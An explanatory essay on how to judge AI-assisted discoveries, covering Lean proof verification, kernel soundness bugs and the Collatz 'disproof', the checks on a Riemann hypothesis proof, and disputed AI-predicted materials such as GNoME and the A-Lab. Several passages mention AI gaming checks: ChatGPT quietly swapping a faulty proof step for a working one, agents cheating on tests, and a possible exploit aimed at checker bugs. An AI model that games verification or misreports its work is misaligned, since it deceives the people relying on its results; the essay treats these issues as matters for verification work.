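Buzzard's example is a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The code still compiles because it defines the statement without proving it.

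People would soon notice this particular mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the code had required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would have been true simply because it applied to no numbers, and a one-line proof would have compiled.

Reading a formal statement can take a few minutes or many weeks. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contains a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts have examined. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines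 of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the code proves it. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list. If one group's definition were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not reveal a mistake that makes the statement weaker, such as a definition of "simple group" that excludes some simple groups.

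The Lean code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems that came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. A reader who sees a "Lean" label beside a paper should find out which theorem the label refers to.

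Sometimes the formal statement covers only the famous part of a claim. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the sphere's smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to judge that claim from the papers themselves.

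This kind of overstatement is easy to make by accident. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project makes the computer check the whole project. Someone other than the author should compile it, because otherwise readers have only the author's word that it compiles.

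Checking a proof can be too large a job for an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory almost at once. He told the company he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. On his own machine, he had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete a user's files.

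A proof that fails to compile isn't always wrong. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under newer versions of Lean, and the site repaired both without changing their statements. Anyone announcing a proof can avoid this confusion by naming the Lean version they used.

### Does it prove that statement?

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. An author can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Lean will compile the file with a warning. The author can also add the hard part as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or change a definition so that a familiar term means something easier to prove. People on the Lean forum look for altered statements and extra axioms when they receive claimed solutions to famous problems, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Logan offered in 2025.

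Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, including a version of the axiom of choice, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner showing that set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic can each be translated into the other, with some additional assumptions. Lean's logic is therefore about as safe as the set theory most mathematicians trust.

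A tool called Comparator automates most of this. Someone writes the intended statement, without a proof, in a "challenge" file, and the tool compares it with what the submitted code proves. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator's approval guarantees that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it, provided the kernel is correct and the sandbox works. A person still has to read the challenge file and decide whether it states the theorem correctly.

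An otherwise careful formalisation can still include assumptions that the original theorem doesn't make. GPT-5.6-Sol worked on the algebra paper for eight days, but a comparison with the manuscript on August 9 showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that weren't in the paper. The code was valid but proved a weaker theorem. The next day, after further work had removed those assumptions, Lean accepted the results under the paper's conditions.

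### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI help. It had no gaps and passed both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in the programming language Rust.

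The disproof was wrong. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have proved the Collatz conjecture, or that 1 equals 2.

Lean's chief architect explained what had happened in a report four days later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean users can define new types of mathematical object and nest these definitions inside one another. While processing certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped parameters that the definition named but never used, so it never checked them. A nonsensical expression in one of these parameters could lead the kernel to accept a contradiction. Lean's normal input stage would have rejected the expression, but the definition in this proof went directly to the kernel.

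Bailey's checker, nanoda, did check the place that the official kernel skipped. But the copy that accepted the disproof was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug, which left the name of a type unverified in another kind of expression. That bug let the old nanoda accept the expression hidden from the official kernel. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part.

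Two unrelated bugs can still cause failures that aren't independent. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one in a million faulty proofs. If the bugs are unrelated, a faulty proof written in good faith would pass both about once in a trillion times. Someone searching for a faulty proof that passes both is much more likely to succeed, because they can target both bugs and need only one such proof. Kumar thought the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

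So far, the danger seems to come mainly from people who ask an AI to look for such bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless explicitly asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). That is reassuring about most AI-written proofs, but agents do cheat on other tests, and few people had been looking for long.

### Repairs and a criticism

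De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes. It found several, all of which nanoda would have caught, and the team fixed them. The online version of Comparator began to run an up-to-date nanoda by default.

The larger repair came in October, when Lean began to include four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs about their behaviour. The proof for con-leche shows that everything the kernel accepts is consistent, provided that a certain version of set theory is consistent. This rules out mistakes in writing the checker, the kind of error that caused the Collatz failure.

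Con-leche could still give a wrong answer if there were a bug in Lean's compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a program in Rust, which has a different compiler. He used another tool to prove that con-ron follows the same checking method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers, so a proof that passes both checkers is very well protected against compiler bugs.

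This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. The kernel could in principle have accepted a faulty proof because of a bug, but the bug would have had to affect this particular proof, and con-leche would then have had to make a mistake on the theorem in question. Claude also wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under Breitner's supervision, but people can check the soundness proof, so they don't have to trust Claude's judgement of other proofs it has written.

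Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thought that relying on extra checkers was the wrong approach. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He proposed making the kernel smaller instead. Lean's kernel handles complicated definitions itself, whereas Isabelle builds them outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in building them can't produce a contradiction.

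Paulson is right that a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs, and Lean's developers have since begun to simplify theirs. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had such bugs. His case against second checkers is weaker. He wrote two days before de Moura's report, which showed that a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof and that nanoda caught every further bug Selsam found. Those bugs show that a second checker could stop a false theorem that someone had announced, but not that one ever has, because they came from a deliberate search.

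### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, four months after the Collatz disproof, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, with no comments and no accompanying paper. A written version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it (Maier). Experts could not realistically read the proof, so they began by testing the code.

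Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his checks (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). All times are in UTC on November 20:

- At 16:43 every file had compiled without an error. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so nobody had altered its definitions.
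- By about 18:17 Lean's official kernel had rechecked every file and rejected none.
- At 19:05 nanoda accepted the full proof.
- At 21:19 con-leche accepted it too, and confirmed that the five main theorems matched statements that used only Mathlib's definitions.
- By about 21:55 lean4lean had accepted every file. Five had exceeded its default time limit and passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

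The log also records checks that gave no verdict. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they didn't support one type it used. Sutherland noted that this was not a rejection. When he last updated this version of the log, at 22:05, Comparator and a slower run of the official kernel had not finished.

On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof satisfied all four of Buzzard's criteria. Everyone who had compiled the code had obtained the same file of raw proof steps. The checkers worked from that file, which contains no running code, so nothing malicious in Alpöge's source could interfere with them. Michael Rubinstein had also repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Both he and Sutherland ran their tests with Anthropic's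 Claude Code, which would have been a worry if they had published only a verdict, but they also published their logs or scripts so that other people could repeat the work.

The table gives an illustrative probability that the hypothesis had been proved, updated as each piece of evidence arrived. It starts from the 0.5% suggested earlier for a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the likelihood ratios are guesses.

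| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone claims a proof | – | 0.5% |
| The claimant is a number theorist at an AI company and has released the Lean code | 40 | 17% |
| An outsider compiles it and finds only standard axioms | 100 | 95% |
| Nanoda accepts it | 5 | 99% |
| Con-leche accepts it and confirms the statement | 20 | 99.95% |
| The two communities certify it after many repeated checks | 5 | 99.99% |

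The later ratios are small because each counts only what a check adds to the ones before it. Nanoda would have a far higher ratio if it were the only check, but after the official kernel has accepted a proof, nanoda is useful mainly for exposing a kernel bug. A ratio of 5 means it would have exposed four-fifths of the remaining ways for the claim to be wrong. Errors that all the checkers might share also limit how much another one can add.

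The same method would have left a reader doubtful about the Collatz disproof, even without knowing about the bugs. Suppose that the conjecture had a 1% chance of being false and that, if it was, an AI-assisted attempt had a 1% chance of finding a disproof. The prior would then be one in 10,000. Using the ratios in the table, successful checks by compilation and nanoda would have raised it only to about 5%.

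Another proposed proof of the hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft (Torres).

Suppose that months of reading without a reported fatal error had a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability that Masullo's draft was correct would have risen from 0.5% to about 9%. If reports of problems are ten times as likely for a wrong proof as for a right one, they would have lowered it to about 1%. That ratio is only ten because an AI can mistake an unfamiliar argument for an error, and some real gaps are repairable. After months, the expert readers had settled much less than the Lean checkers, even though they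 had far less to read.

Logan's 2025 forum claim did not reach even the third row of the table, because the only report that his code compiled came from Logan himself.

Lean established that the hypothesis is true long before anyone understood why. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument, but its second draft still reduces the main step to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao placed Alpöge's result at the least "digested" end of a range of AI-assisted proofs. He put a proof about fluid flow that people could read at the other end.

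Volunteers cut the proof's 17.5 million lines by about a fifth within days (Dehaye, 2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*). On November 25, a group at Anthropic working with Claude released a rewritten version, whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. It proves the same five statements, and all six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's test. The rewrite adds little to the probability that the result is correct, which was already near 100%, but it is short enough for people to study.

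### When the theorem is proved and the paper is not

Most AI-written theorems come with a paper and Lean code. The code may confirm only the theorem, though readers naturally assume it confirms the paper too. An AI that has to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it can replace a written step that doesn't work with one that does.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a simple claim:

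$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{for } x \geq -1$$

They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factored the left-hand side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1, so the factorisation is wrong. When they asked ChatGPT to write the faulty proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and Lean had checked it, but the proof they had supplied was still wrong.

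Bastounis and colleagues found larger differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it released a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5. The two versions use different infinite series for their bounds, so the Lean proof isn't a translation of the written one.

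In another place, the paper and the code give different bounds on the effect of pressure, and neither bound can easily be derived from the other. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but that OpenAI's paper still needs the usual scrutiny from experts. They don't claim that the paper's written proof is wrong.

The difference matters most to someone who wants to use part of the paper. A mathematician who needs only the main theorem can rely on Lean, but one who borrows the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives relies on a step that Lean has not checked. The version with *m* + 5 would be safer.

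Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do for every case. But this result concerns every possible text, and it doesn't prevent people from comparing one paper with one Lean file. Bastounis and colleagues found the discrepancies this way, with some help from ChatGPT.

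The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could have similar gaps because of how the company produced them. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, a model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then put the results into Lean. Because the written chapters and the code came from separate steps, an error could enter one without affecting the other. For example, if a chapter states a condition the wrong way round and the Lean code has it right, the chapter needs correcting, but the mistake casts no doubt on the theorem in Lean.

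Authors can close much of this gap by linking the written and Lean versions. *PaperFormalizer* sets each assumption in a Lean theorem beside the corresponding phrase in the paper and marks anything the paper leaves unstated. An author can then confirm that the statements agree without having to read the Lean proof. This covers only the statements, so a faulty written argument for a correctly stated lemma could still go unnoticed.

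### What a second proof adds

Once Lean has checked a theorem, the largest remaining doubt is often whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A second proof in ordinary language can settle this if its author starts from the theorem in words, but running more Lean checkers can't, because they all check the same formal statement.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example. Stating it formally requires defining an algorithm and a single step of computation, and a careless definition could make the theorem easy to prove. If one step could multiply numbers of any length, for instance, a program could do an enormous amount of work in a few steps, and 3-SAT would become much easier than it is on a real computer. Lean would accept a proof about such a machine, even though the result would be irrelevant to the hypothesis that theorists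 cared about.

OpenAI's Lean proof could have contained such a mistake, but Anthropic's separate paper and the two simpler proofs that followed help rule it out. Complexity theorists know what the hypothesis means without looking at anyone's code, so a proof based on that knowledge is unlikely to repeat a mistake in OpenAI's definitions. Suppose the Lean check left a 1% chance of such a mistake. If a simpler proof was 30 times as likely to appear when the result was true as when it was false, one such proof would reduce that chance to about 0.03%.

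Even so, later proofs are not completely independent of the first. People who have heard that a conjecture is false know which answer to look for and may borrow the main idea, along with any mistake in it. A short proof partly makes up for this because many people can read it in full. It can also help readers see which other problems remain as hard as before, which a Lean check alone doesn't show.

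A second proof gives the most protection against error when it uses a different construction. One of OpenAI's results from August disproved Connes' rigidity conjecture, which said that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of groups for which this fails. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) disproves the conjecture with two explicit groups of its own. The conjecture is false if either construction works, even if the other contains an error.

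## Checking a new material or molecule

To check a new material, someone has to make it, identify what the furnace produced, and find out whether anyone had made it before. No program can check a material the way Lean checks a proof. Computers propose candidates far faster than laboratories can test them, so many announced materials exist only as calculations.

### Six stages of a physical discovery

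A new crystal has to pass six stages between a computer's suggestion and a product, and each needs its own evidence. The costs in the table are rough figures for one inorganic crystal.

| Stage | Evidence that settles it | Rough cost | What an announcement may call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | A program gives a formula and a position for every atom | Seconds of computing | A discovery |
| Computed to be stable | A quantum-mechanical calculation gives it a lower energy than its competitors | Hours of computing | A stable material |
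| Made | A reaction yields a solid with the right elements in it | Days or weeks in a laboratory | A successful synthesis of the target |
| Correctly identified | Measurements fit the predicted crystal better than any known material | Days of expert work, or more if the sample is impure | A new material |
| New | A thorough search finds no earlier report of it, even under another description | Hours or days of expert reading | A breakthrough |
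| Useful | It does better than existing materials in realistic tests | Often years | A product |

The last column lists words that belong to a later stage. A reader can usually find the actual stage by asking what the announcer has physically done.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a set of neural networks that predict the energy of a crystal. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe how their programs altered known crystals to produce more than a billion candidates, from which the networks picked the promising ones. The team then calculated the energies of the selected candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation in quantum mechanics, and trained the networks on the results before the next round. By the end, more than 80% of the structures the networks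 selected were stable according to DFT.

That test compares a crystal with its competitors. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other materials, containing the same elements in the same proportions, has a lower energy:

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{crystal}} - \min \sum_i w_i E_i$$

Each *E* is an energy per atom, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the atoms that end up in competing material *i*. A crystal with a Δ*E* above zero can lower its energy by breaking up into the mixture.

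Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which competing structures it is compared with. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases, but when Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind also compared the new structures with one another, only 381,000, about 17%, remained stable. At least 5,000 crystals that older databases had listed as stable also no longer qualified once GNoME's structures were included, and Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to rule out some of theirs in the same way.

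Other researchers had independently made 736 of the 381,000 crystals GNoME proposed, or about 0.2%. Hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so this is not a success rate. The matches are good evidence that GNoME can propose crystals that exist, but they don't show how many of the others could exist.

DeepMind's announcement presented predictions as discoveries. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) described "the discovery of 2.2 million new crystals", including "380,000 stable materials". Berkeley Lab announced the same result more carefully, writing that the researchers "predict" that 380,000 of the crystals are stable.

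Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), then examined the list for compounds that were new, believable and useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they report "scant evidence" of any that were all three. About 11% of the 384,870 entries in the published database contain radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, many of which exist only in tiny amounts. DeepMind had also highlighted 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries, but Cheetham and Seshadri note that the examples contain elements that usually break down at a battery's voltages.

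Their most serious criticism is that GNoME gives every atom a fixed position, so it puts two very similar elements in separate places in the crystal. One entry contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a furnace, these ions would almost certainly mix at random over the same positions, producing a variant of a known type of crystal.

DFT misses this because it describes crystals at absolute zero, where the lowest energy always wins. At higher temperatures disorder has an advantage of its own, since there are many more ways to be disordered than ordered. If two elements in equal numbers share positions that make up a fraction *x* of all the atoms, order survives only below a temperature of roughly

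$$T \approx \frac{\Delta E_{\text{order}}}{x\,k \ln 2}$$

where Δ*E*₍order₎ is the energy per atom that scrambling the two elements costs and *k* is Boltzmann's constant.

In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026), scrambling took a median of 0.0001 electronvolts per atom in 23 GNoME entries, compared with 0.036 in ten crystals that people had made. If a quarter of the atoms are involved, the formula gives temperature limits of about 7 and 2,400 degrees above absolute zero. Crystals with the lower limit would be disordered in any laboratory. But the 23 entries had already failed a plausibility test, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is across the whole list.

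Cheetham and Seshadri examined one property, symmetry, across GNoME's whole list. Placing similar elements in separate, ordered positions makes a crystal less symmetrical, and about a third of GNoME's entries belong to four symmetry types that all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among known crystals lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of those crystals. Such a large difference is hard to explain unless artificial ordering affects a great many entries.

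Nobody has a reliable count, though. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes an automated search that found a known disordered parent for only 0.73% of 50,000 sampled GNoME structures. That figure is a minimum because the search can find only parents already in the databases. A manual inspection found plausible parents for many more structures.

Whether the entries are new depends on whether they need a new structure or only a new set of elements. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten at random and found that each had the same basic structure as a known crystal, which gives about 95% confidence that at least three-quarters of the list do too. However, *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) reports that only 3.6% of 5,000 publicly released entries used the same set of elements as any known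 compound reported since 1980. Both findings can be right, since replacing one element with a similar one gives a new set of elements in an old structure. Chemists count some such compounds as new, as Cheetham and Seshadri acknowledge. Most of the problems come from entries that would be new only if two nearly identical elements occupied separate positions in the crystal instead of mixing.

GNoME's makers didn't withdraw their count. Aykol (2024), a co-author of the paper, still listed more than 400,000 new stable inorganic materials in slides for an industry talk that October. Cubuk had sounded more cautious a month earlier, suggesting that AI might be better at improving known materials. Latitude Media's *The case for using AI to refine existing materials* (2024), which reports his remarks, adds that AI models had not yet discovered any new material fit for deployment.

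The list could still be very valuable. Even if only 1% of the 381,000 turned out to be makeable and new, that would be about 3,800 compounds. A reader should treat the list as suggestions, each with a low prior probability of success.

### How X-rays identify a powder

Chemists usually identify a powder with X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

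$$\lambda = 2d \sin\theta$$

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so a detector that sweeps through the angles records a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where they are. In Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

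An ordered crystal and its disordered version can have almost the same X-ray diffraction pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, give the example of Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. In the predicted crystal, the two metals occupy separate sites in a cube about 4.2 ångströms wide. At the usual X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives a peak at a detector angle (2θ) of 21.1°. If the metals mix at random, the layers halfway between become identical to the others and cancel that reflection, so the first peak is near 37°. A robotic laboratory reported making this compound, but the sample's pattern had no peak at 21°. The sample was therefore an ordinary mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, of a kind chemists had studied for years.

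The peaks that would reveal an ordered arrangement of atoms are sometimes too weak to see. X-rays scatter from electrons, so they barely distinguish iron from cobalt, which has only one more electron. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) calculated that in two of their samples any peak due to iron–cobalt order would be at most 0.04% as high as the strongest peak. Ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well.

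When a predicted crystal and a known disordered material fit a diffraction pattern equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so a reader has to rely on the priors, which favour the known material. An excellent fit to the predicted crystal is therefore weak evidence on its own, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much worse the known alternatives fit. Neutron diffraction can distinguish some elements that X-rays can't, and a single crystal gives more reliable information than a powder, though growing one takes extra work.

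### The A-Lab's 41 materials

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software analyzed the diffraction patterns and chose what to try next. A synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

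Leeman and colleagues went through the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 compounds it classed as full successes, they found faults in the analysis of 35:

- For 24, nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known.
- For 18, the fit was so poor that it proved nothing.
- For eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
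- Three were in the main database of known crystals already.

Some compounds had several of these faults. For one compound, the only clear sign of order would have been a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Five others appeared to be related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as definitive. But anyone who claims a new material has to show that known ones explain the data less well, so the critics didn't need to prove that each sample was a known material. The A-Lab's software had mostly looked for evidence confirming the new materials.

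Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied on LinkedIn that a human could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but that the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (quoted in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*). In *Author Correction*, published later in Nature, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

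In the corrected version of their paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) report a success rate of 36 out of 57. An online copy of this version still has a summary line saying that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds", so someone who reads only that line would not learn of the dispute.

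The counts of 36 and zero are not as contradictory as they seem, because the corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The A-Lab could therefore succeed by making a compound that chemists already knew. The two groups still disagree about whether some targets were present at all, but the correction largely concedes that the materials were not new. The A-Lab did show that robots can run chemistry with little supervision. Its team also published the failures, including that only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their targets.

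Even the critics missed an earlier report of one A-Lab compound, Ba₆Ta₂Na₂V₂O₁₇. Leeman and colleagues had criticised the evidence for it but had not listed it as previously reported. Takafumi Yamamoto and colleagues noted in a 2024 abstract, reproduced by QxMD, that another group had made it in 2003.

### MatterGen's tantalum–chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen, which appeared in January 2025, designs crystals with requested properties, such as a particular stiffness. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues synthesized one of its designs, TaCr₂O₆, and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target (*A generative model for inorganic materials design*, 2025). Their sample was a disordered version of the predicted crystal.

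The team had tried to guard against the A-Lab's mistake. Their list of known materials included 117,652 disordered ones, and they had written software to compare ordered predictions with them, but it missed a match. Juelsholt (2026) showed in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the sample had the same structure as a tantalum–chromium oxide on the team's list, which chemists first reported in 1971. The two descriptions looked different partly because one was rotated by 90 degrees.

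Tantalum makes up half of the metal atoms in the 1971 oxide and should have made up a third in MatterGen's. Juelsholt refitted the team's data and got 43%, which is closer to the old compound than to the prediction. The original fit distorted the proportions by treating the atoms as motionless, which is impossible. Juelsholt accepts that his own figure may also be inaccurate, because the team did not describe its instrument.

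Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, so it was new in a narrow sense. But tantalum and chromium mix over a wide range of proportions, and anyone could produce endless "new" materials by changing the ratio slightly. Juelsholt would count a new ratio as a discovery if nobody had explored that part of the range, or if it had a better property. This one doesn't qualify, since the 1971 oxide is stiffer, at 181 gigapascals against 169. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites the case as a sign that disorder still causes difficulty for models like MatterGen.

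Other evidence for MatterGen is stronger than this compound. The model reproduced more than 2,000 crystals that people had made but that were not in its training data. Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen suggestions that were already known, apart from some iron-based oxides.

The meaning of "stable" also varies between teams. Zeni and colleagues call a structure stable if its energy is no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above that of its competitors, and 75% of MatterGen's structures met this condition. Only 3% had a lower energy than every competitor on the team's largest list, a standard closer to what GNoME's makers meant by "stable".

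### Trying to make the predictions

The most informative evidence comes from chemists who choose a set of predicted compounds, try to make them all and report every result. Di Gianluca and colleagues did this in 2026 with 34 compounds listed as stable or nearly so in three large databases, none of which was GNoME's list. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week and compared ordered and disordered models for each.

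Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal of the right composition, though two had a different structure from the one predicted. Three of the eight were already known. The team had used the databases to screen out known compounds, but one database had labelled an already reported compound "theoretical". The A-Lab's team had relied on the same label to choose its targets. By the strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound whose composition nobody had reported, three of the 34 predictions succeeded, or 9%. With so few cases, the true rate for similar predictions could be from about 2% to 24%.

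Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe earlier tests, which had very different results:

| Test | Targets tried | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

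Gautier and colleagues studied one well-understood family of compounds and chose targets whose computed energies were far below those of competing phases. The prior for a new prediction should therefore depend heavily on the type of compound and the size of that energy margin. A single success rate for all "AI materials" would be a poor starting point.

Some quick calculations can raise the prior before anyone tries to make the material. In the 2026 test, 11 of the 34 targets passed three filters. They were unlikely to be disordered according to a separate model, had a lower energy than their competitors in one of the databases, and had atoms that would return to their places after a small push. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Passing all three filters therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 9, which raised the probability of success from 24% to 73%. The team found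 these filters by looking at the same 34 results, so the ratio will probably be lower for the next set.

An AI's predictions can be wrong and still guide researchers to a discovery. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, reports that the researcher Montoya and his co-authors picked six targets from an AI's predictions and ended up with one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe what seems to be the same work, and say that the new compounds were not the predicted ones.

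### Proteins that bind

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. According to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature, about 11% of the designs bound.

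OpenAI's 11% figure includes the failures, so it is more useful than a handful of successes would be. It is a good rate because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that binds. Specialized biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the figure doesn't measure what GPT-6.2 can do alone.

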